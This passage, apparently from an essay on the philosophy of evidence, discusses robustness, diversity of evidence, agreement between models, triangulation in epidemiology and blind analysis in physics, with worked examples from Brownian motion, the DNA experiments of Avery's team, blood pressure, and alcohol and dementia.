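The hair alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 percent, and so does the blood alone, but together they lower it to 33 percent. This happens because the two traits are related, and in a different way inside the town than outside it. The laboratory tests for hair and blood are unrelated, and both gave correct results.

Stegenga and Menon therefore require the results to be unrelated both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. If each result also supports the hypothesis on its own, the two together will always support it more than either does alone. They admit that the increase may be small and that scientists will rarely know whether the condition holds. They accept Schupbach's point that results are often related when the hypothesis is false, but think their condition correctly describes one kind of independence.

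### Schupbach's account

Schupbach stops defining diversity as independence and considers the purpose of each new experiment instead. On his account, a new way of detecting a result adds support when the hypothesis would explain finding the result by the new means and a rival explanation that has survived so far would explain *not* finding it. If the result then appears, it counts against the rival. His earlier paper, *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, credits the idea to the philosopher Paul Horwich, who had also described diverse evidence as evidence that eliminates alternatives.

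Brown checked that currents and evaporation were not responsible for the movement, but after his first observation it could still have come from the odd shape of the pollen he used, from something in all pollen, or from several other causes. The table lists the later experiments in order. Its percentages are invented to show how the reasoning works. They start at 10 percent for movement inside the liquid, 85 percent for the five listed rivals combined, and 5 percent for explanations nobody has thought of.

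| Where the movement appears | Rival removed | Rival's starting probability | Probability that the movement comes from the liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarkia* pollen in water | | | 10% |
| Other pollens | The unusual size and shape of *Clarkia* grains | 30% | 14% |
| Other organic matter | A sexual drive in pollen | 20% | 20% |
| Powdered minerals | A vital force in living matter | 20% | 33% |
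| Other liquids | Something peculiar to water | 10% | 50% |
| Different light, containers and ways of suspending the particles | A disturbance from outside the liquid | 5% | 67% |

Brown's minerals included a fragment of the Sphinx, and a sexual drive could not explain the movement of its particles. Some changes did affect the movement, notably changes in the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. Those results also mattered because they indicated what the movement depended on.

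Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis h explains a result e with a formula that he developed with Jan Sprenger:

explanatory power = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

P(h | e) is the probability of the hypothesis given the result. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the result doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis. In the step to powdered minerals, the probability that the movement comes from the liquid is 33 percent if the minerals move and zero if they don't. The explanatory power of the liquid over the movement is therefore (0.33 − 0)/(0.33 + 0), or 1. By the same formula, the vital force has an explanatory power of 1 over the minerals' staying still.

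Formally, a successful step requires that both hypotheses explain the earlier detections, that they compete, that each has a power close to 1 over the opposite outcomes of the new test, and that the result then appears. Schupbach proves that if the two hypotheses exclude each other, such a step always raises the probability of the one that survives. In the table, where every other explanation predicts the new detection with certainty, the increase has a simple form:

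new probability = old probability / (1 − q)

Here q is the rival's probability just before the test. The vital force had a probability of 40 percent by then, so ruling it out multiplied the liquid's probability by 1/0.6, from 20 to 33 percent. Ruling out a far-fetched rival, with a q of 1 percent, would hardly have changed the liquid's probability.

Rival explanations don't always exclude each other. Molecules could jostle the particles while a vital force also moved some of them. Schupbach counts such explanations as competitors if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. Ruling out the vital force then supports the molecular explanation in a different way, because the earlier observations can count in its favour once nothing else accounts for them. He argues that the increase in support will typically be considerable in these cases too.

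On this account, two nearly identical experiments can differ in the way that matters. Replacing pollen with powdered stone, while keeping the same water, dish and microscope, rules out a rival explanation that more experiments with pollen could not. Conversely, very different experiments can all fail to rule out the same rival explanation, as happened in a famous argument about genes.

In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that DNA was the substance that could turn a harmless type of pneumonia bacterium into a dangerous one. Stegenga and Menon list six kinds of evidence for this conclusion. The substance had roughly the same chemical composition as DNA, absorbed ultraviolet light like DNA, moved like DNA in an electric field and had a suitable molecular weight. It still worked after treatment with enzymes that break down proteins and RNA, but not after treatment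 with an enzyme that breaks down DNA.

Critics suspected that a trace of protein was the active ingredient. All six tests used material purified in the same way, and the chemical tests could have missed protein making up as much as 5 percent of it. A sample that was 95 percent DNA would have looked like DNA on the first four tests even if the protein was the active ingredient. The protein-digesting enzymes might have failed to reach a protein wrapped in DNA. Only the result with the DNA-digesting enzyme was hard for the critics to explain, because destroying the DNA should not have disabled a protein. By Schupbach's standard, that result was stronger evidence against the protein explanation than the four measurements together.

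Avery's team was right about DNA, even though the shared purification step made its evidence weaker than it looked.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The last row of the table stops at 67 percent because one-third of the remaining probability belongs to explanations that nobody has proposed. No experiment in the sequence targets them, and a scientist who ignored them would have reached 100 percent. Schupbach includes a catch-all hypothesis in his proof for this reason, but his account doesn't show how to estimate its probability. The OPERA team's rerun with short bunches of protons was a good experiment by his standard because it ruled out the main suspected explanations, but nobody had listed a loose cable among them.

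Kuorikoski and Marchionni's broader kind of variety helps here. A method that changes almost everything can remove errors that its users have never imagined, whereas changing one thing removes only the errors connected with it. But they agree that if a result disappears after a single change, that change shows where the error was. When two completely different methods disagree, the source of the error is much less certain. They see the two strategies as complementary, which seems right. Researchers should vary a single factor when they suspect a particular fault, and change as much as they can when they have no specific faults left to test.

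Lehtinen makes a more technical objection in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. An explanatory power close to 1 means that the next detection is almost certain if the hypothesis is true. Lehtinen argues that researchers could be that confident only if the new test differed from the old ones in ways they already thought unimportant, in which case they would learn almost nothing from it.

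In Brown's case, this objection seems to confuse the probability that mineral dust will move if the movement comes from the liquid with the overall probability that it will move. The first is 100 percent, but in the table the second is only 60 percent beforehand, because the vital force may be the true explanation.

Lehtinen is right that few hypotheses make the outcome of the next test so certain. Mineral grains might be too heavy to move visibly, for instance. But the reasoning still works without near-certainty. Suppose the dust has an 80 percent chance of moving under every explanation except the vital force, and a 10 percent chance under that one. Seeing it move then raises the probability of the liquid explanation from 20 to 31 percent, compared with 33 percent in the table. Schupbach's condition is therefore stricter than the idea behind it requires.

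### How to count methods, and what to do when they disagree

Stegenga doubts that there is a general way to tell whether two methods are distinct, such as whether a second brand of microscope counts as a new method. He has suggested that methods are distinct if their doubtful assumptions are independent, but scientists then need a way to tell which assumptions are doubtful. Kuorikoski and Marchionni answer that no general rule is necessary because researchers can often find out by experiment whether two methods go wrong together. For example, researchers came to trust functional MRI after they electrically stimulated a monkey's brain and saw the expected response in the images, even though the physics of the signal was still unclear.

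Hudson argues that if only independence mattered, and not variety, a scientist could triangulate with one method, which he finds absurd. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that one method can be enough. For example, the best way to find the average height in a town is to keep drawing random samples in the same way, provided that the sampling and measuring are unbiased. Variety matters because few methods are free of bias.

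Hudson also argues that a reliable method doesn't need support from other methods, and that combining unreliable methods doesn't help. This overlooks partly reliable methods, which do strengthen one another if their errors are unrelated.

Stegenga thinks disagreement is the harder problem, and he distinguishes two forms of it. Results are inconsistent if one method supports a claim and another contradicts it. They are incongruent if they are expressed in such different terms that comparing them requires further assumptions. For example, a result in mice, a mathematical model and a doctor's experience may all bear on one question but can't be compared directly.

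His example, from 2009, is the spread of influenza. Many clinicians thought the virus spread only by contact, including large droplets over short distances, because outbreaks seldom spread over long distances and doctors and nurses rarely caught influenza from patients unless they had cared for them closely. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air. They cited a grounded aircraft on which one passenger infected many others, experiments from the 1960s in which prisoners breathed in the virus through filters, and mathematical models of sneezes. Animal studies gave mixed results.

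The question had practical consequences, because health workers would have needed expensive, individually fitted masks against airborne spread but only cheap surgical ones against contact spread. In 2007 the British Department of Health wrote that the "balance of evidence" favoured droplets and contact. Stegenga complains that the department did not explain how it had weighed the evidence. He argues that telling scientists to collect more kinds of evidence does not help here, because having different kinds of evidence created the problem.

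Kuorikoski and Marchionni agree that nobody has a general formula for combining such results. They advise scientists to be only as confident in a conclusion as they are in their judgement of how reliable each method is, and to suspend belief if they have no basis for that judgement. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide whether to order masks.

Schupbach's account suggests a partial remedy, which is to look for an observation that the competing explanations predict differently, instead of gathering more evidence for either one. Such an observation might not have singled out one explanation in this case, because a virus can spread in more than one way. The department itself added that airborne transmission might also occur.

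### Why agreement between models is different

Scientists also vary theoretical models and trust a result more when it stays the same. The biologist Richard Levins defended this practice in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model simplifies, but he argued that if models with different simplifications give the same result, it probably doesn't come from the simplifications.

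The standard example concerns predators and prey. In the simplest model, with x prey and y predators:

growth of prey = αx − βxy

growth of predators = δxy − γy

The prey breed at rate α and the predators die at rate γ, while β and δ describe what happens when they meet. The populations balance when there are γ/δ prey and α/β predators. A poison that kills both at rate k reduces α by k and increases γ by k, so the balance moves to (γ + k)/δ prey and (α − k)/β predators. If α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, there are 50 prey and 10 predators without the poison, and 70 prey and 8 predators when k = 0.2. The poison increases the prey population even though it kills prey, a result called the Volterra principle. The model assumes, unrealistically, that prey can't hide and that predators never get full, but biologists have also derived the principle from models without those assumptions.

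In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that such models are not independent, because they share core assumptions and their agreement may reflect only those. Competing models can't even be logically independent, since the truth of one implies that the others are false. Models also differ from experiments in a more basic way, because a model's result follows from its assumptions. Lehtinen explains in *Allocating Confirmation with Derivational Robustness* that deriving a result again does not collect new evidence. A biologist who derives the Volterra principle from another set of equations has not observed any more animals, whereas Brown learned something about mineral dust when he saw it move.

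*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reports a general consensus that agreement between models is not, by itself, evidence that their shared result is true of the world. The dispute is about whether such agreement can contribute anything when combined with observations.

Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober renewed the criticism in 2025. As Lehtinen describes their argument, the statement that certain assumptions imply a certain result is a logical truth. In standard probability theory, every logical truth has a probability of 1 from the start, so learning one can't change the probability of anything. Existing accounts of how robust models support a hypothesis therefore don't describe any increase in support.

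Lehtinen replies that real modellers don't know in advance everything their assumptions imply, and proposes two rules. When modellers derive a result from a new set of assumptions, they should become more confident that each assumption in the set is needed for it. When they derive the result without a certain assumption, they should become less confident that it is needed. Once biologists have derived the Volterra principle from a model in which prey can hide, they can stop worrying about the simplification that prey cannot hide, and attach more importance to the core assumptions the models share.

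People do learn from proofs, so the reply reasonably answers the argument from logical truth. But modellers learn in this way how the result depends on the assumptions, and Lehtinen accepts that this isn't yet empirical support. It can become empirical support indirectly. Suppose several climate models that treat clouds differently all derive both the observed warming and future warming from rising carbon dioxide. The temperature record supports the first result. If both results depend on the same core, the record also gives some support to the second. Without the extra carbon dioxide, the models typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C, which is further evidence that the core matters.

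Margherita Harris has criticised both main defences of agreement between models. In *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021), she objects that an earlier argument by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni needs a kind of independence that models can't have. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes this but maintains that modellers can gain a little confidence each time they show that a false assumption is unnecessary. High confidence would require them to deal with every false assumption.

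In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines Schupbach's claim that his account works for models as well as for experiments. Molecules in a liquid explain why dust moves, but a fact about the climate cannot by itself explain what a computer calculates. Harris compares this to a bathroom scale, whose reading depends on both the person's weight and whether the scale works. A hypothesis that explains why models agree must therefore say that their shared result is true and that all the models are adequate to detect it, for reasons other than luck.

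Because of this, Schupbach's conditions fail when two models make incompatible assumptions, for example about how clouds form. If a scientist believes that the difference matters and concludes that at most one model can be adequate, the hypothesis that both are adequate has a probability of zero. If the scientist believes that the difference doesn't matter, the models are bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they won't.

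Harris allows that such agreement can still have value. She imagines a room in which only one person saw a murder, and the detective doesn't know which one. If everyone in the room separately names the same suspect, the witness must have named him too. The agreement is therefore good evidence, even though the detective can't explain it by supposing that they were all witnesses.

Most climate scientists probably don't know whether a difference in cloud assumptions matters. Harris argues that they face the same difficulty, because they are unsure which of the two positions they are in. This step looks weaker, because someone who is unsure can give some probability to both models being adequate and some to the first result being an artefact of its cloud assumptions. Agreement from a second model would then count against the artefact, much as mineral dust counted against the vital force. It would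 not count against a mistake that both models share, such as omitting the same feedback.

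## Triangulation: choosing methods whose biases differ

Brown could test one possible explanation at a time by changing the particles, the liquid or the dish. Researchers who study the causes of disease can rarely do this. They can't make people smoke or drink for forty years, so they use triangulation instead.

The term "triangulation" comes from surveying. A surveyor who can't reach a mountain can sight it from two points a known distance apart and calculate how far away it is. Lawlor and colleagues argue that the comparison holds because researchers can't measure an unbiased effect directly either and have to estimate it using several methods.

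### The five criteria

Lawlor and colleagues propose these minimum criteria:

1. The researchers compare at least two approaches, and preferably more, whose main biases have unrelated sources.
2. All the approaches address the same causal question.
3. The comparison allows for differences in when the exposure happened and how long it lasted.
4. The researchers name the main biases of each approach.
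5. Where they can, they also state which way each bias probably pushes the result, and they preferably include approaches with opposite biases.

The first criterion concerns the source of a bias, not its name. Confounding, for example, can affect a cohort study, a randomised trial and a genetic study. In the cohort it usually comes from habits or circumstances that nobody measured well, in the trial from someone tampering with the random assignment, and in the genetic study from differences in ancestry. Because these sources differ, they are unlikely to lead all three studies to the same wrong answer.

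Triangulation normally ends in a judgement rather than a pooled estimate. A meta-analysis averages study results on the assumption that each is an unbiased estimate of the same effect. Researchers who triangulate expect some of their estimates to be wrong, so an average would have no clear meaning.

### Why opposite biases help

Suppose that method A can only overestimate an effect and method B can only underestimate it. If the samples are large enough to ignore random error:

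result A = true effect + a

result B = true effect − b

We don't know how large the biases a and b are, but neither can be negative, so the true effect must lie between the two results. If A gives 12 and B gives 9, the effect is between 9 and 12. If both methods could only overestimate, the same results would show only that the effect is at most 9, and it might be zero.

Exact agreement between methods with opposite biases is even more informative because it can occur only if both biases are zero, whereas two methods that both overestimate will agree whenever their biases are equal. All of this depends on knowing the direction of each bias, which is often difficult. One method may have several biases that act in different directions, and Lawlor and colleagues warn that some become apparent only once the analysis has begun.

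Researchers can sometimes build opposing biases into a single study by using two comparison groups. Suppose they ask people with bowel cancer about a suspected cause and compare their answers with those of healthy people. Patients looking for a reason for their illness may over-report the exposure, which would exaggerate its effect. The researchers can also use patients with other cancers as a comparison group, since they are likely to search their memories just as hard. But if the exposure causes those cancers too, this second comparison will understate its effect on bowel cancer.

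This approach worked well for testing whether breastfeeding makes children thinner. Cohort studies had found that breastfed children later had a lower body mass index (weight relative to height). In Britain, better-off and better-educated mothers are more likely to breastfeed, and their children may be thinner for other reasons. Researchers found no such association in five groups in poorer countries, where better-off mothers were no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to breastfeed.

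In a trial in Belarus, researchers also randomly assigned 17,046 mothers to a programme promoting breastfeeding or to usual care. The programme considerably changed how mothers fed their babies, but it made no difference to the children's body mass index at six and a half or at eleven and a half. The trial's most likely bias was in favour of breastfeeding, since the programme might have encouraged healthy habits in general. This bias could have produced a false benefit but is unlikely to have hidden a real one, so the lack of benefit is persuasive.

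### Inherited genes as a natural experiment

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited gene variants to estimate the effect of something they influence, such as blood pressure. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random, so a child receives a variant by chance, much as a patient in a randomised trial receives a treatment. People with and without the variant should therefore be similar in income, diet and most other respects. Illness later in life can't change which variant they inherited, so the method also avoids mistaking an effect of the disease for its cause.

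The calculation divides one difference by another:

effect of the exposure = difference in the outcome between carriers and others / difference in the exposure between carriers and others

When the outcome is a disease, researchers usually measure it as the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a variant raises systolic blood pressure (the pressure when the heart contracts) by 1 millimetre of mercury, or mmHg, and carriers have 3 percent higher odds of heart disease. If blood pressure is the only link between the variant and heart disease, an extra 10 mmHg multiplies the odds by 1.03¹⁰, an increase of about 34 percent.

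The method requires that the variant affects the exposure, that it is unrelated to the confounders, and that it affects the outcome only through the exposure. The last condition is usually the most doubtful, because many genes affect more than one trait. Ancestry can also confound the estimate if a variant is more common in a group that has more of the disease for other reasons. Most variants have small effects, so the samples must be very large. If the variants predict the exposure poorly, the estimate is biased towards zero when the differences in exposure and outcome come from separate samples, and towards the ordinary confounded association when they come from the same people.

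### Negative controls

Epidemiologists also use negative controls, comparisons in which no real effect is possible, to look for bias. In studies of smoking during pregnancy, the control is often the father's smoking. Women who smoke in pregnancy differ from other women in income, education and other ways, and their partners tend to differ in the same ways. But a father's smoking can't act on the baby through the womb as the mother's does. If the father's smoking predicts the child's health as strongly as the mother's, the cause is probably something about the family.

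The comparison can also indicate how large the bias is. Suppose that babies are 200 grams lighter on average if the mother smokes and 50 grams lighter if only the father does. Confounding could then account for about 50 of the 200 grams. This estimate is approximate because some of the father's smoke may reach the mother, and the same circumstances may affect mothers' smoking more than fathers'.

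Hammerton and Munafò (2021), in *Causal inference with observational data*, describe a study of smoking in pregnancy and autism that combined this control with ordinary statistical adjustment and Mendelian randomisation. The results did not fit a causal effect. Hammerton and Munafò also give an example where the outcome serves as the control. Smoking is associated with suicide and could plausibly contribute to it, but it is associated just as strongly with being murdered. Smoking is very unlikely to cause someone to be murdered, so there is reason to doubt that it causes suicide.

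Lawlor and colleagues checked the link between breastfeeding and obesity by comparing it with reports of pigeons and mice in the home. In a large British cohort, breastfed children were less likely to be obese at age seven. Their parents were also less likely to report pigeons getting into the house, by about the same amount as for obesity, and more likely to report mice. Since breastfeeding doesn't affect whether pigeons or mice get in, the families must have differed in other ways, and those differences could also explain the obesity result.

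Genetic studies need such checks too. Hammerton and Munafò report evidence that variants linked to smoking are also associated with differences among seven-year-olds, who have not started to smoke, which suggests that the variants have other effects. In *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024) plan a similar check for a study of whether smoking in pregnancy causes depression in the child. If a mother's smoking variants affect the child only through smoking in pregnancy, they should make no difference when she did not smoke.

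### Different designs with the same bias

Even a trial and a genetic study can share a side pathway. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by blocking an enzyme called HMG-CoA reductase. Suppose researchers estimate how much LDL contributes to heart disease by dividing a statin's effect on heart disease in a trial by its effect on LDL. They then do the same with variants of *HMGCR*, the gene for that enzyme, and get the same answer.

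Lawlor and colleagues would not count this as triangulation. The variants mimic the drug, so if blocking the enzyme also protects the heart through a route unrelated to LDL, both studies will overestimate the benefit of lowering LDL. There is some evidence that statins change a wide range of other fats in the blood, though when Lawlor and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether these changes matter for the heart. A study of variants that lower LDL without involving the enzyme would complement the trial better.

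Whether the side pathway is a problem depends on the question. If researchers only want to know whether blocking the enzyme prevents heart disease, the pathway is part of the effect they are measuring. The trial and the *HMGCR* variants are then quite a good pair, because a fault in the trial's randomisation is unrelated to ancestry.

Several statistical adjustments of one dataset fail more obviously as triangulation, because they all leave its unmeasured confounding in place. But researchers can triangulate within one dataset if they use different designs. For example, they can compare siblings in the same cohort as a Mendelian randomisation. The sibling comparison removes confounding by whatever the family shares, including things nobody recorded. Hammerton and Munafò are slightly more permissive than Lawlor and colleagues and allow triangulation between statistical methods, though they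 consider it weaker. One of their examples is fixed-effects regression, which follows changes within each person and so removes confounding by that person's stable characteristics. This exception seems reasonable, because ordinary adjustment leaves that source of confounding in place.

### Blood pressure and heart disease

In 2014 Brian Ference and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence on how much lower systolic blood pressure reduces coronary heart disease. Lawlor and colleagues later worked out the biases to be expected in each. The percentages for trials and genetic studies are rounded figures from Wang, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Association between systolic blood pressure and low-density lipoprotein cholesterol*:

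| Approach | People | Expected bias | Average exposure | Reduction in risk per 10 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 drug trials | 109,797 | Exaggerates | 4.6 years | About 20% |
| 61 cohort studies | 958,074 | Exaggerates | 13.2 years | In between |
| Genetic studies | 22,223 with heart disease, 64,762 without | Probably little | 54.9 years | About 50% |

The cohort studies probably overestimate the effect because they did not fully adjust for body fat and height. The trial figure is probably too high because the drugs also lower diastolic pressure (the pressure between beats), but Ference and colleagues attributed the whole benefit to systolic pressure.

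All three approaches indicate that lower blood pressure prevents heart disease, but the genetic estimate of the effect was the largest. It should have been the smallest if the methods were measuring the same effect and had the expected biases. Ference and colleagues attributed the difference to length of exposure, since a trial measures the effect of a few years of lower pressure, whereas people who inherit lower pressure have it all their lives. Lawlor and colleagues accept this explanation and conclude that the three sets of results are broadly consistent.

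The explanation is plausible, since arteries clog slowly, but three estimates are a weak test of it. If the benefit built up at a constant rate, a 20 percent reduction in 4.6 years would become a 93 percent reduction in 54.9 years, far more than the genetic studies found. The explanation therefore requires the benefit to build up more slowly over time, and if that rate can vary as needed, it will fit almost any three estimates that rise with exposure. It predicted only their order, which would be right by chance one time in six.

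The cohort's figure of 13.2 years is also doubtful, because it is counted from the first measurement. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, point out that people who drink heavily when they join a study have usually done so for years. People who have high blood pressure when they join have probably had it for years too.

Wang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 people. For people who joined by the ages of 55, 60 and 65, they estimated how much a genetic tendency to higher blood pressure raised the risk of developing heart disease afterwards. Each extra 10 mmHg multiplied the odds by 1.30, 1.29 and 1.37, respectively. The effect did not clearly rise with age, but the test could hardly have detected a rise. If the effect built up at a constant rate, the odds ratio would increase only from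 1.30 at age 55 to about 1.36 at 65, which is within the youngest group's 95 percent interval of 1.12 to 1.51.

The size of these estimates is a bigger problem for the explanation. Odds 1.30 times as high for an extra 10 mmHg are equivalent to odds 23 percent lower for 10 mmHg less, and even the top of the interval is equivalent to only 34 percent lower. The 23 percent figure is much closer to the trials' 20 percent than to the 50 percent from earlier genetic studies, so these data leave little difference for lifelong exposure to explain.

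When Wang and colleagues also counted people who already had heart disease, the effect of the genes weakened with age. An extra 10 mmHg was associated with 62 percent higher odds in the youngest group but only 17 percent higher odds in the oldest. They suggest that genes may matter less later in life. This may be true, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and a simple build-up of risk would not predict a weaker effect with age.

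Wang and colleagues do report one finding in favour of accumulation. A genetic tendency to higher pressure before 55 raised the risk even after they allowed for pressure at later ages. But largely the same variants influence pressure at both ages, so the effects of earlier and later pressure are hard to separate. They also advise caution because their variants were weak predictors for this purpose.

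The evidence for LDL cholesterol is better. Wang and colleagues cite their earlier finding that longer trials produce larger reductions in heart disease for the same reduction in LDL. This supports the idea that the effect accumulates over time, without relying on genetic data. Gutierrez and colleagues add that trials consistently show roughly 40 percent of the effect found in genetic studies of LDL. A stable ratio is useful because it lets researchers make a prediction that the next result could contradict.

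Without such a constraint, differences in exposure could excuse almost any disagreement. Lawlor and colleagues, for example, estimated how much heavier a baby is if the mother's fasting blood glucose during pregnancy is higher by 1 millimole per litre. A trial and a genetic study both gave more than 300 grams, while cohort studies gave about 115. The trial covered only the last 11 weeks of pregnancy and the cohorts the last 12 to 14, while the genetic study reflected exposure throughout.

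The trial should have given the smallest figure if the effect built up over time, and the genetic study should have done so if only late pregnancy mattered. Neither pattern appeared. Lawlor and colleagues suggest that the effect does build up and that the trial exaggerated it because nobody had monitored glucose in the comparison group. They had expected that bias beforehand, and they call for more evidence. But a less careful researcher could try explanations based on timing, duration and bias until one fitted the numbers.

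Treur and colleagues recommend writing down in advance what each method should show if the effect is real and if it isn't, including any differences due to the length of exposure. If the methods then disagree in a way the researchers predicted, the disagreement need not weaken the case for a cause. An explanation proposed after the results are known, such as the idea that the effect of hormone replacement therapy depends on when women start it, is a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

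### Alcohol and dementia

Sometimes nobody can run a trial that would answer the question. Several studies have found less dementia among light drinkers than among people who drink nothing. To test whether alcohol protects against dementia, researchers would have to assign young adults to decades of drinking or abstinence. A large American trial of moderate drinking and heart disease ended early, and it was designed to last only ten years and include nobody under 50.

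Gutierrez and colleagues therefore list the available designs, with the assumptions behind each and what researchers found:

| Design | Main weaknesses | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort studies, 73,330 people | Unmeasured differences in income, health and past drinking, which probably exaggerate any protection; some people die before they can develop dementia | Lowest risk of dementia at no more than 12.5 grams of alcohol a day |
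| Twins in Sweden and Finland | Few pairs drink differently; errors in diagnosis, which pull the result towards no effect | Sweden: no clear difference between abstainers and people drinking up to 12 grams a day. Finland: lowest risk at up to 5 grams |
| Two genetic studies | Variants may have other effects; drinkers who survive to old age may be unusual; little power to detect a curve | One: risk of Alzheimer's disease rises steadily with drinking. The other: no link with risk, but earlier onset |

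The list makes it easier to judge how strong the evidence from each result is. The cohort studies support protection, but their main bias would make drinking look protective even if it weren't. Hammerton and Munafò note that some people stop drinking because they are already ill, which makes abstainers look less healthy. The Swedish twin data show no clear benefit, but this is weak evidence against one because errors in diagnosis would hide a modest effect. The Finnish twin data point the other way, but the estimate is imprecise.

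The two genetic studies are the least exposed to confounding by income or past illness, and neither found any protection. This is the best reason to doubt that light drinking helps. It isn't conclusive, because the test for a curved relationship included only current drinkers and so could not show whether light drinkers do better than abstainers, which is what people most want to know. The genetic studies also concern Alzheimer's disease, while the other studies concern dementia of all kinds.

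A list like this can also show which study to do next. Medical records usually describe a person's illnesses well but their education and income badly, and surveys tend to do the opposite. People with diagnosed illnesses see doctors more often, so records may pick up more of their dementia. A survey that tests everyone avoids this problem but misses people who drop out or die between visits. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest studying the same population with both sources, ideally with some people appearing in both, so that researchers can check one against the other.

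### Agreement that comes too easily

When studies are imprecise, their results can appear to agree even if one of them is biased. Suppose one method is unbiased and another overestimates by 5 units. If each has a typical random error of 1 unit, a standard test will detect the disagreement 94 percent of the time. If the typical random error is 5 units, the test will detect the disagreement only 11 percent of the time, and the researchers will usually report that their methods agree. Wolters concludes that triangulation needs large studies. In the breastfeeding example, the comparisons of brothers and sisters were too imprecise for Lawlor and colleagues to use as support for either side.

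Different methods may also measure different things. Dementia studies may count diagnoses, memory loss or falling test scores, and researchers can't always convert one measure into another. The populations studied may differ too. If breastfeeding is associated with thinner children in Britain but not in poorer countries, the reason might be confounding in Britain or a real difference in breastfeeding's effect. The trial in Belarus makes confounding the more likely explanation. Wolters suggests applying several methods to one dataset to find its most likely biases before comparing countries.

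Triangulation is also open to selective reporting, because it gives researchers more results to choose from. Suppose that each of six designs has a 20 percent chance of wrongly showing an effect, and that their errors are independent. Two designs chosen beforehand will both wrongly show an effect 4 percent of the time, but if a team tries all six, at least two will do so 34 percent of the time. Gutierrez and colleagues add that a team could try several negative controls and report the one that suits its hypothesis. They think registering the plan in advance should help, though nobody has properly evaluated this for triangulation.

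Finally, the biases may all be in the same direction. Gutierrez and colleagues accept that triangulation may then add no confidence, even if the researchers have followed every other step. They recommend adding evidence from other kinds of data and other fields.

### When nobody knows which method to trust

Everything so far depends on researchers knowing something about how their methods go wrong. The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois often did not know this about his own. In the 1890s he wanted to find out what Black families in Philadelphia earned, but few kept written accounts. He had four ways to estimate a family's income: the family's own report, the usual pay for their occupations, the working time they said they lost, and the home's appearance, rent and lodgers. He distrusted all four, so he used at least three to place a family in an income bracket.

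*Vindicating Methodological Triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker 2019) defends this practice by treating each method's answer as a vote. The researcher accepts the answer with the most votes and breaks ties at random. Suppose there are four income brackets, and each of three methods gives the right one a third of the time and each wrong one two-ninths of the time. Voting raises the chance of getting the right answer from 33 percent with a single method to 36 percent. With enough methods of this kind, the vote becomes almost certain to be right.

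Heesen and colleagues also show that voting can help when only one method is any good. Suppose one of three methods is always right, the other two are no better than guessing, and the researcher doesn't know which is which. Taking a vote among the three is better than choosing one at random and sticking to it. A researcher who knew which method was good should use it, but they argue that social scientists often learn whichever method their teachers used, which is not very different from choosing at random.

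Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, objects to the random choice in a tie. He examines the case of one perfect method, two that guess and three possible answers, and finds that voting beats a random choice of method only because of lucky tie-breaks. He proposes that researchers should take the vote but withhold judgement if there is a tie:

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
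| Choose one method at random | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Vote, and break ties at random | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Vote, and withhold judgement in a tie | 56% | 22% | 22% |

Withholding judgement gives as many right answers as a randomly chosen method and half as many wrong ones. Whether it is better than breaking ties at random depends on how bad it is to have no answer. Trpin proves that withholding is at least as good if having no answer is worth at least the average of a right answer and a wrong one. A lower value is often enough. In this example, a tie-break is right only one time in three, so if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, having no answer needs to be worth only one-third.

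This condition seems easy to meet for a scientist deciding what to believe or publish. It is harder for someone who has to act, such as the official deciding whether to order masks against influenza, because giving no answer may have the same consequences as giving a wrong one. Trpin restricts his argument to belief for this reason. His proposal also works better for answers that fall into categories than for measurements, since two measurements are almost never exactly equal.

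Neither side of this debate deals with shared bias. Heesen and colleagues assume in their theorems that each method errs independently, and they leave related errors to later work. But if the two guessing methods in Trpin's example shared a fault that made them always guess the same answer, they would outvote the perfect method whenever they disagreed with it. The vote would then be right only 33 percent of the time, much less often than a method chosen at random.

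Heesen and colleagues recommend counting two methods as one if they nearly always give the same answer. In this example, that raises the vote's success rate to 67 percent. But two excellent methods would also nearly always agree, and counting them as one would discard good evidence.

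## Tests that expose and measure shared error

To find a shared error, researchers have to make a change that would alter the result if the error were there, because counting agreements won't reveal it. They can hide the answer from people who might lean towards it, or change some parts of an experiment and keep others. If they already know which inputs several results share, they can calculate how far a mistake in each input would shift all of those results.

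### Hiding the answer from the analysts

Physicists use blind analysis to keep the expected answer from influencing their work. In a simple version described by Junk and Lyons, the analysis program adds a secret, fixed number to the measured value, and the analysts see only the sum. Once they have settled every step of the method, they subtract the secret number and publish the result.

Team A in the earlier example stopped looking for faults when its result fell from 105 to 91, close to the textbook's 90. The true value was 100. If the program had secretly added 17 to each result, the team would have seen 122 and then 108, and would have had no reason to stop at 108. Correcting the other two faults would have given 114 and then 117, and subtracting 17 would have left 100.

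The program adds the same offset to every result, which hides the answer but not the differences between results. The analysts can still check whether daytime data agree with nighttime data, or whether the two halves of the detector give the same result.

An offset does not help in a search for a new particle, where the question is whether a signal exists. Physicists instead choose their selection rules using simulated data, or real data from places where the signal should not appear, and only then look where it should. They may also tune the rules on a small part of the real data if they leave that part out of the final result. In either case, they must agree beforehand to accept what they find.

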